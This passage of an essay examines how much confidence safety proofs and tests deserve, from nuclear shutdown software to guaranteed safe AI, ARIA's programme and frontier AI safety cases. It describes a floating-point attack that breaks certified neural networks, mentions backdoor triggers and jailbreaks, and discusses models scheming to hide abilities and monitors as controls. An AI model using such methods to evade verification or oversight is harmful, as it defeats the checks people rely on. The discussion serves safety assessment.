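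A second argument does help, and the safety analysis for CERN's Large Hadron Collider had three in sequence. Physicists expect any tiny black hole to evaporate at once. If that is wrong, a black hole would be dangerous only if it could quickly shed its electric charge, and the physics suggests that it couldn't. If that is wrong too, cosmic rays should already have made black holes that swallowed white dwarfs and neutron stars, yet astronomers still see such stars. Each argument reduces the doubt left by the others, to the extent that they don't fail for the same reason. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the analysis's two authors, nevertheless spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure should reassure a listener no more than 10⁻¹⁵ would, because the chance of a mistake in the argument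 is far greater than either.

For ordinary probabilities, a flawed report could have overstated the risk just as well as understated it. But a reported failure probability of 10⁻⁹ leaves almost no room for the true value to be lower and a great deal for it to be higher. A proof is the extreme case, since it puts the chance of failure at zero and any correction has to be upwards.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own estimate. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should believe the report's 10⁻⁹, the remaining 10 per cent chance that 10⁻⁶ is the right figure gives an overall risk of about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's estimate.

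Rushby's 10⁻⁸ for a pair of shutdown systems needs the same correction. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument for multiplying the two probabilities is flawed, perhaps because both systems depend on a power supply that nobody considered. Suppose also that the pair is then no better than the main system alone, which fails on one demand in 10,000. This adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷, making the total about eleven times the calculated figure. Even a flawless proof of the backup would not reduce the added 10⁻⁷. To reduce it, somebody would have to trace every cable and pipe in the plant that the two systems share.

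## When a successful proof lowers confidence

British safety arguments have often had two "legs", separate lines of evidence for the same claim. The safety case for Sizewell B's main protection software had two, and a British defence standard suggested using a proof as one leg and statistical testing as the other. If something is wrong with one leg, the other may still hold, but both can share a weakness, just as two shutdown systems can share a power supply.

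In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculated how much confidence a proof and tests might together give that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The proof shows that the software has no faults if its specification is right. The assessor sees a 10 per cent chance that the specification is wrong, so the proof alone gives 90 per cent confidence. The tests would also give 90 per cent confidence if they resembled real service, but the assessor sees a 10 per cent chance that they don't, which leaves 81 per cent. If the doubts about the specification and the tests are independent, the proof and tests together give 98.1 per cent.

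Bloomfield and Littlewood thought the two assumptions were unlikely to be independent. A team that finds its tests unrepresentative has learned that it doesn't understand the plant very well, so it should doubt its specification too. If the two assumptions were always false together, the proof and the tests would give 90 per cent confidence, no more than the proof alone.

In this calculation a second leg may not raise confidence, but it can't lower it, because the doubt about each assumption stays at 0.1 whatever the results of the proof and the tests. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) let the results change those doubts and found that a successful proof can lower confidence in safety. (This is David Wright, a reliability researcher, not the philosopher who wrote about Moore.)

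### Littlewood and Wright's model

The claim is again that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The model has six variables:

- the system's true probability of failure on demand, which nobody can observe
- whether the specification is right
- whether the test oracle, which decides if each output is correct, is right
- whether the proof succeeds
- whether the tests show any failures
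- whether the assessor accepts the claim.

The specification affects both the quality of the system and the quality of the oracle. The result of the proof depends on the system and the specification, and the result of the tests depends on the system and the oracle. Littlewood and Wright study only the case in which everything goes well, so the proof succeeds, no test fails and the assessor accepts the claim. They use these probabilities, where s is the system's probability of failure on demand and n is the number of tests:

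| Result | Flawless system | Imperfect system |
|---|---|---|
| Proof succeeds, specification right | Fairly high | Low |
| Proof succeeds, specification wrong | 1 | 1 |
| No test fails, oracle right | 1 | (1 − s)ⁿ |
| No test fails, oracle wrong | 1 | 1 |

The second row reflects the deliberately cautious assumption that a wrong specification lets any system pass. Littlewood and Wright also assume that a system is more likely to be unreliable if its specification is wrong.

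In this model a successful proof is always some evidence against the specification, because success is certain if the specification is wrong and less than certain if it is right. But the proof also supports the claim, by ruling out most of the unreliable systems that have a right specification. Confidence in the claim rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

### From 0.99972 to 0.77064

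Littlewood and Wright searched numerically for beliefs that would make favourable evidence lower an assessor's confidence. In one example, the assessor is 99.97 per cent sure that the specification is right. If it is, the system almost certainly meets the target, failing on average about once in 8,400 demands, but has only a 0.0014 chance of being flawless. If the specification is wrong, the system almost certainly misses the target. The assessor's confidence that the system meets the target is 0.99972.

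Then the proof succeeds. To see what the assessor should conclude, imagine ten million such systems.

| Specification | Systems | Meet the target | Pass the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,997,156 | Practically all | About 9,550 |
| Wrong | 2,844 | Practically none | 2,844 |

About 13,800 of the systems with a right specification are flawless. The proof succeeds for 60.5 per cent of these, or about 8,350, and mistakenly succeeds for another 1,200 that have faults. The chance of success is therefore 9,550 in ten million, or about 0.001, when the specification is right, and 1 when it is wrong. About 12,400 systems pass, and 2,844 of them, or 23 per cent, have a wrong specification, so confidence in the claim drops to 0.77064.

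The formula a + (1 − a)r gives the same answer if the specification is the only doubtful premise. The credence in that premise, a, has fallen from 0.9997 to 0.7706, and r is about 0.0002. An assessor who kept the old value of a would have missed the fall.

Only about one system in a billion had a correct specification and still missed the target, so the proof could rule out hardly any unreliable systems and gave the claim almost no support. It was much better evidence for the stronger claim that the system is flawless. The assessor's credence in that claim rises from 0.0014 to about 0.67, even as the credence that the system meets the more modest target falls.

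The model also gives an odd result when a proof fails. Under the assumption that a wrong specification lets everything pass, a failed proof would show that the specification was right, and confidence in the claim would rise to within about one in a billion of certainty. No regulator would treat a failed proof as the best possible outcome. The assumption is conservative when the proof succeeds, but it leads to dangerous overconfidence when the proof fails.

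Littlewood and Wright think the assumption may exaggerate the drop, but that a milder one would still produce some of it. With their numbers, confidence would fall to 0.971 if a wrong specification let a system pass only one time in ten, and to 0.997 if it did so one time in a hundred. The effect disappears at about one in a thousand, where a system is no more likely to pass under a wrong specification than under a right one.

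### Adding a proof to successful tests

In a second example, the proof raises the assessor's confidence by itself but lowers it after testing. The assessor starts with a confidence of 0.8001 that the system meets the target.

| | No proof | Successful proof |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.8001 | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 0.999627 | 0.9671 |

The assessor is again almost sure of the specification, but thinks there is about a one in five chance that the system misses the target. The proof rules out nearly all the possibilities in which it does. It also raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.0003 to 0.0385, because the proof had only a 0.0085 chance of succeeding if the specification was right. Overall, the assessor becomes more confident in the system.

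The tests rule out the same unreliable systems but leave much less doubt about the specification, still only 0.0004. If the proof comes after the tests, it has very few unreliable systems left to rule out, but its success is still just as much reason to doubt the specification. The doubt about the claim rises 88-fold, from 0.000373 to 0.0329.

Successful tests can also lower confidence, even without a proof. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 0.99583 to 0.66803. This assessor expects the system to meet the target but still fail about once in 2,500 demands, which would mean about seven failures in these tests. When none appears, the assessor suspects that the oracle is missing them, and the credence that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.006 to 0.47. When the oracle is wrong, the specification is often wrong too, and so the system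 is often unreliable.

The search found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence, and Littlewood and Wright conjecture that none exists in their model. In one case, 19,921 successful tests after the proof raised confidence only from 0.67018 to 0.67025. Littlewood and Wright present this as an example of nearly worthless testing, but it is also another example of a proof lowering confidence, since the tests alone had given 0.70759, almost four percentage points more than the tests and proof together. This assessor's initial credence that the specification was right was only 0.57.

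### How shared doubts erode the gain

A second leg can also reduce doubt considerably. In Littlewood and Wright's favourable example, the doubt is 0.12 with either the proof or the tests alone, and 0.045 with both. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give 0.014.

This example is more favourable than it looks. Littlewood and Wright describe the specification and the oracle as positively associated, but the beliefs they give make the association negative. The oracle has a 0.71 chance of being right if the specification is wrong, and only 0.38 if the specification is right. These beliefs reproduce the published doubts. If the association is made positive and equally strong, their formula gives a doubt of 0.091 with both legs, so the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two-thirds.

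Another of their examples shows the effect of correlation more clearly. The specification and the oracle each have a 0.8 chance of being right. The system has a 0.5 chance of being flawless if the specification is right, and a 0.2 chance if it is wrong. If the specification is right, the proof has a 0.1 chance of giving the wrong verdict. The tests ran 4,602 demands without a failure. The middle row of the table contains the published figures, and the other two rows are calculated with the same formula.

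| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt, proof alone | Doubt, tests alone | Doubt, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (independent) | 0.12 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 0.20 (always wrong together) | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.104 |

When the doubts are independent, adding the proof to the tests halves the remaining doubt. In the last row, the proof increases that doubt. After the tests, nearly all the remaining unreliable systems have both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle. The proof can't rule these out, because a wrong specification lets them pass, but it does rule out some good systems with a correct specification.

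In this example, a successful proof starts to lower confidence when the oracle is also wrong more than about 70 per cent of the time that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright wonder whether a correlation at the high end of their range is plausible. It doesn't seem far-fetched if the engineers derive the specification and the oracle from the same document, because an error in that document would then appear in both.

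### Do realistic beliefs produce the effect?

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether any of this happens when real experts judge real systems. They admit that some beliefs in their most dramatic examples look unlikely, such as near-certainty that a specification is right. In the two-leg example, the assessor also gives substantial probability to the system failing on almost every demand, which would be a strange belief about a system that was ready for a proof and 10,000 tests.

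Littlewood (2007) was a little bolder in a keynote talk that year, *Limits to Dependability Assurance*. He was not sure whether the effect could occur in practice, but said it was "difficult to justify ruling this out". He thought, though he was not certain, that the model's simplifications did not cause the effect.

The example with correlated doubts suggests that he was right not to rule it out, since its beliefs are fairly ordinary apart from the correlation. But the example still assumes that a wrong specification lets everything pass, and the effect is weaker in practice than in the model. The model treats a proof as a single test of a finished system, whereas real engineers usually find faults while attempting the proof, repair them and try again, so success is no longer a surprise. If the assessor in the first example had given the team an even chance of finishing the proof with a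 right specification, confidence would have fallen only from 0.99972 to about 0.9994, even before counting the benefit of the repairs.

Whether a success can lower confidence also depends on the claim. If the claim is that the system is flawless, tests without a failure can never count against it, because a flawless system always passes. Littlewood and Wright prove this for tests alone and for tests added to a successful proof. They do not guarantee the same for the proof itself, because in their model a flawless system may fail its proof.

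Salako and Zhao (2022) later found the same kind of reversal using a different method. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they consider an assessor who states only a few beliefs, and calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs. In one example, the assessor is 75 per cent sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and needs confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, every success raises confidence, but if the assessor thinks that successes might come in runs, confidence rises at first and then falls, even as testing continues without a failure.

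A very long run of successes can lower confidence for much the same reason. The run might come from an excellent system, from one that falls just short of the target but happened to meet only easy demands, or from a test oracle that misses failures. As the run gets longer, a cautious assessor has to give more weight to the last two explanations. A few failures can help because they show that the tests can detect failures, though the assessor then needs many more successes.

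The reversal disappears if the system might be flawless. When Salako and Zhao give a reactor protection system a 70 per cent chance of having no faults, more successful tests never reduce confidence. But if the assessor gives a 1 per cent chance to successes coming in runs, the guaranteed confidence still can't go above about 98.6 per cent. A proof can be a good reason to think a system might be flawless, so it may make a long test campaign worth running.

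These results use less peculiar beliefs than Littlewood and Wright's first examples, but they are worst cases and concern tests more than proofs. Nobody in this line of work has asked practising assessors what they believe about a real system and then calculated whether a successful proof should lower their confidence. On present evidence, the effect is a real possibility when the specification and the oracle have a common origin, but probably rare otherwise.

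### Would the proof have succeeded anyway?

A successful proof is evidence of safety only if it was more likely to succeed for a safe system than for an unsafe one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking this before relying on any evidence, using I. J. Good's measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence supports the claim and negative if it counts against the claim. In their earlier example of the test oracle, adapted from Littlewood and Wright's model, passing the tests has a likelihood ratio of about 3, and first requiring a testable specification raises the ratio to about 7.5. For the assessor whose confidence fell to 0.77064, the ratio was about 0.001, so the measure was strongly negative.

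Few inspectors could estimate these probabilities for a whole plant. It is easier to ask of each premise whether the proof would have succeeded as easily if that premise were false. For the shutdown controller, the answer depends on the premise.

| Premise | If it were false, the proof would succeed | A success should make the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The thermometer is accurate | Just as easily | No more or less credible |
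| The specification demands enough | More easily | Less credible |
| The specification has the right threshold, and the programmer got the threshold from another source | Less easily | More credible |
| The build tool reports failed proofs | More easily | Less credible |

The third row is the case that Littlewood and Wright's cautious assumption leaves out. If the specification contains 2,758 and the programmer, working from the plant's calculations, wrote 2,785, the proof will fail and somebody will find the typing error in the specification. A successful proof therefore supports the specification as well as the code.

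Suppose the inspector's credence in the specification is 0.95, and the proof has a 0.6 chance of succeeding if the specification is right. If the likely error is a missing requirement, the proof might have a 0.9 chance of succeeding when the specification is wrong. A successful proof then lowers the credence to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.045), or 0.927. If the likely error is a wrong number that the code doesn't share, that chance might be 0.1, and a successful proof raises the credence to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.005), or 0.991.

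Planting faults in the code, as described earlier, directly tests how easily the proof succeeds when it shouldn't. The inspector can also ask the engineers, before they start, how many faults they expect the proof to uncover. seL4's developers found 144 defects while verifying their C code. If the proof had succeeded at the first attempt, they should have suspected the specification or the tools. IronFleet's faulty build tool would have been easy to catch this way. If the controller's engineers expect to find five faults in their page of code and the proof succeeds the first time, the inspector should have them delete the line that switches the trip output on and run the proof again.

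## Proposed safety proofs for AI systems

Engineers can compare an ordinary program with its specification line by line. Most current AI systems are neural networks, in which training sets millions or billions of numbers, and nobody writes down how the network should use them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should still have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee.

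Proponents of safety proofs argue that testing alone can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a network, a hidden response to a secret trigger, and testers who didn't know the trigger might have almost no chance of finding it. A proof would cover every input, including the ones an attacker would choose.

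### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components, and each brings premises with it.

| Component | What it is | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world | The world behaves as described |
| Safety specification | A mathematical definition of acceptable effects | Whatever meets the definition is safe |
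| Verifier | A procedure that proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't | The procedure is sound, and the AI in use is the one it examined |

Suppose the plant's owners want a neural network to run the coolant pumps. The world model describes how the coolant's temperature responds to each pump command. The specification requires the temperature to stay below 500.3 kelvin, and the verifier proves that the network's commands keep it below that limit from any permitted starting state. K is that proved fact, and A is the claim that everything in the right-hand column is true.

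Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The options for the world model include a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, a causal model that experts have audited, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics. The most ambitious specification would encode everything humans might want in every context. Verifiers have eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read, and only the top three would give a strong guarantee.

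These rankings do not measure credibility, though they are easy to misread that way. A specification of everything humans want would support the strongest conclusion, but engineers are also most likely to get it wrong. An assessor needs to estimate *a*, the credence that all the premises are true, separately.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Most of the criticism concerns the world model. Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, engineers would struggle to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds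 says in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that one group of proposals requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Harms that spread through society are harder still to model. Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm can depend on who reads it, what they already believe and how others respond. No established theory predicts these harms well enough to support a proof.

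Dalrymple and colleagues' world model could contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, rather than an exact prediction. The verifier would then have to show that the AI is safe whichever behaviour occurs. That works as long as the set includes what people really do, but the larger the set, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. If the model allows a reader to do anything after seeing a cake recipe, it allows one who sets fire to the kitchen, so the verifier can't approve the recipe. If the engineers exclude that reader, they are relying on a theory of human psychology, and the safety guarantee depends on that theory being right.

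*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's authors, replies to the critics. A commenter on that reply raises this difficulty, asking how anyone could construct a model of human psychology that is certain to leave nothing out. The commenter also asks, if the answer is to use AI only for tasks that people can verify, what share of economically valuable work those tasks make up. Both questions seem fair, and the second is more useful because someone could measure the answer.

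The proposal includes a broader answer to the objection that the world is too complex. Every plan for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and stating the beliefs helps reviewers find the doubtful ones. But some plans need far weaker beliefs than others. For example, an operator who switches off an AI when it behaves oddly needs a working alarm and a working switch, but not a model of society.

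They also argue that an AI able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. A burglar needs to know only one way into a building and can change plans on the way, while a proof that the building is secure has to cover every way in.

Finally, they say that engineers can include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps deserves a credence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If an AI system acts once a second for a day (86,400 steps), ε must be below about one in 8.6 million for the credence to reach 0.99. The formula handles doubt correctly, but it requires an estimate of ε. Engineers might be able to support such a low figure for a model of a pump, but nobody could for a model of public opinion.

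### Proofs of a small probability of harm

Dickson described the supporters of guaranteed safe AI as expecting proofs of a zero failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a researcher in formal verification and machine learning, replied that this was unfair because the specification can set a maximum probability of harm, and the verifier then only has to show that the risk stays below it.

He is right about the proposal, but a proved probability is still conditional on the world model. As with the flawed risk calculations discussed earlier, most of the risk may come from the possibility that the argument doesn't apply.

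Other critics think the obstacles are mathematical. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. A similar objection is that no procedure can verify every possible program. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of guaranteed safe AI replies that engineers don't need one, because they can design their systems to be easy to verify. This is a good answer for software, where seL4's developers did much the same, but it is weaker for the world model, because nobody can redesign society to make it easier to verify. Another participant strongly favours programs that carry their own proofs,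 but still calls the proposals that Dickson criticises wildly unrealistic.

### What the proof adds when a is small

Suppose a company plans to release an AI adviser to millions of people. From tests, small trials and monitoring, an assessor has a credence of 0.9 that the adviser will do no serious harm to society. The company then finishes a proof based on a model of how people respond to advice. The assessor gives that model a credence of 0.02, and leaves r, the chance of safety if a premise is false, at 0.9. The credence in safety becomes

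0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.902

The proof has added a(1 − r), or 0.002. Nearly all of the assessor's confidence still comes from the tests, trials and monitoring.

The company could easily lose this gain by treating an almost worthless proof as a strong one. If it cuts back on monitoring because it has the proof, r only has to drop from 0.9 to below 0.898 for the adviser to be less safe than it was without the proof. If r dropped to 0.85, the credence in safety would be 0.853.

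Monitoring is useful when a guarantee is conditional, because operators can use it to detect that a premise has failed. A critic of the same reply to critiques calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee, which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional. In one example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a self-driving car has monitors that check whether the assumptions in its world model still hold on the road. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with a smaller specification that it can meet under weaker assumptions. The monitors don't make the main model more accurate, but they raise r.

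This is probably the best case for an imperfect proof. To get the proof, the engineers had to write down the limits of the world model, and a monitor can watch for the car leaving them. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridge-building, where theory helped without being perfect. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory has since reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridge engineers were modelling steel and loads, and they learned from every collapse. A developer who fears a single irreversible disaster can't rely on learning that way.

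A false premise may also be more dangerous with a capable AI than with a simple controller. A thermometer that reads slightly wrong often does no harm, because nothing in the plant searches for ways to exploit the error. An AI that searches many possible plans for the one that scores best may choose a plan because the specification fails to exclude it. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason that specifications for such systems may have to be very accurate. So r should usually be lower for a powerful planner than for fixed code with the same gap in its specification.

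### Narrow tasks

The premises are much more likely to hold for the network that runs the coolant pumps, because engineers understand how water carries heat, the network has only a few possible actions, and years of plant records are available for checking the model. With a at 0.9 and r at 0.5, as for the shutdown controller, the proof accounts for a(1 − r), or 0.45, of the 0.95 credence in safety.

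Other narrow tasks hardly need a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. Both specifications describe what a machine does, so engineers don't have to predict how its output will affect society.

The conclusion is also narrower. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list may still make a dangerous one that isn't on it. A buyer who takes the proof to show that "this machine cannot make pathogens" makes the same mistake as the buyers of the VIPER chip.

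### Certified networks that failed

Researchers have been proving narrow properties of neural networks for years. A common one is robustness in image recognition. An attacker can often make a network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A network is robust for a given picture if it gives the same answer for every version in which no pixel has changed by more than a set amount. This property can be specified in one line, and proving it doesn't require a model of society.

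Even so, many of these proofs had a false premise. They treated the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The verifiers themselves usually calculated with rounded numbers too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could take advantage of this:

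1. They darkened a picture until the verifier only just certified the network as robust for it. Reducing the brightness by less than another ten-millionth of the original would have lost the certificate.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted version of the picture that came closest to being misclassified.
3. They made tiny random changes to that version, within the permitted limits, until rounding errors pushed the real program into giving a different answer.

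The verifier, MIPVerify, was "complete", meaning that it should either prove robustness or produce a counterexample. Jia and Rinard tried 32 pictures of handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, running the networks with five methods of calculation. They broke the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. The certificate failed in 32 of the 64 cases that used a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four methods.

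The researchers deliberately chose pictures at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so these figures don't measure the failure rate for ordinary pictures. The premise of exact arithmetic was false for every picture, so a was zero. For a typical photograph, r was probably close to 1, because the network's answer was nowhere near changing. It was much lower when an attacker could choose the picture.

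Jia and Rinard also tried a verifier called CROWN, which uses cautious approximations and sometimes fails to certify a robust network. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the darkened ones, so the attack didn't fool it. But when the researchers designed the network as well as the picture, they fooled CROWN with all five methods of calculation. This result is a concern for anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept networks from strangers.

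Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for slightly larger changes than necessary doesn't guarantee that the margin will cover rounding errors, because an attacker who designs the network can magnify them. A sound verifier can keep an upper and a lower limit on every rounded result. Some verifiers did this in 2020, but their limits held only for particular ways of doing the calculation, so switching to a faster chip or library could make the premise false again. Another approach is to restrict the network to such coarse numbers that rounding can't affect the answer. Jia and Rinard have built an exact verifier for the most extreme networks of this type, called binarised networks. This approach removes the premise instead of making it more credible, but researchers had done much less work on training such networks to be robust.

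### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a programme in 2024 to put guaranteed safe AI into practice, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on guarantees for AI in such industries.

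In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped the second phase of the industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. ARIA's essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their targets.

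Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA adds that the programme had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption has proved wrong. A guarantee for one carefully controlled deployment protects the public much less if anyone can obtain a dangerous model.

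ARIA doesn't concede the critics' point about world models in either explanation, and it still wants to model power grids, supply chains and clinical trials. But the change moves the work towards systems for which a is higher. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) says that a proof confines a system's behaviour to its specification and so removes whole classes of attack. For software, such a proof requires a model of a processor and of what an attacker can do, but not a model of society. Some critics had already singled out this part of the agenda. Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on making AI itself safe. That objection still applies, because a verified firewall can limit what a badly behaved AI can break into but doesn't make the AI behave well.

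Ammann expects that as AI agents take over writing proofs, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It runs until the end of 2027. One of its open questions is how far it can rely on the AI agents.

### Judging a safety case for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) can still write a safety case without a credible world model, using tests, procedures and expert judgement as evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues consider how much confidence such a case deserves. They apply the Assurance 2.0 method to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks, because it lacks the ability.

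Much of their advice is about looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. For example, a company may have successfully rehearsed taking its AI offline in an emergency. The rehearsal is weaker evidence if executives would hesitate to give the order when it cost them real money.

Developers are badly placed to find such problems because they want their system to pass. Barrett and colleagues recommend searching in stages. The team first attacks its own argument, for example by supposing that the case has failed and asking what most likely caused the failure. Coworkers who didn't work on the case try next, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. The team revises the case after each stage. One outside review of a missile-defence system found that it could launch by accident. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers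 having no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

They compare the process to a trial, where the biases of the defence and prosecution roughly cancel out. The comparison works only if both sides can see the evidence. An outside reviewer who gets a summary of the tests and two weeks to read it would struggle to challenge the proof.

Barrett and colleagues get the probabilities by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The process ended when the estimates were close together, or after five rounds. They first tried it on 100 questions that people had posted on the forecasting site Metaculus after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of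 the site's own forecasters and better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the events happened.

The panel then assessed eight defeaters to the cyberattack case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent. These seven included the claims that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. The panel gave only 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model might scheme to evade attempts to bring out its hidden abilities.

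When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, each estimate varied by only about 4 to 7 percentage points. They count this as an advantage over human experts, whose estimates can differ widely. But consistent estimates could still be wrong, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and therefore the same blind spots. Success at forecasting public events is also weak evidence that a model can predict how a particular company would behave under pressure.

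Taken at face value, the estimates would seriously weaken the safety case. The credence that none of the eight defeaters is right could be at most 0.27, and would be about 0.0003 if they were independent. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could remove or reduce most of these doubts with more work. Even then, they calculate that one fragment of the case, with seven parts that must all hold, would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to reach 95 per cent overall, and a whole case has many more parts. In interviews they cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners viewed such numbers negatively and one viewed them positively.

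They think the estimates are more useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first. As in the earlier ranking of checks on the controller, this means weighing how likely each doubt is to be right, and how much damage would follow if it were, against the effort of investigating it.

A developer can also make the claim easier to support. Confidence in "the system poses no cyber risk" will be low because the claim is so strong. More evidence could support a weaker claim, such as that losses above a stated sum have at most a stated probability. Insurers and security firms have records of familiar attacks that the developer can start from, but no records of new types. The argument therefore has to rely on detecting new types of attack after release, and the developer has to estimate the chance of missing something nobody has seen before.
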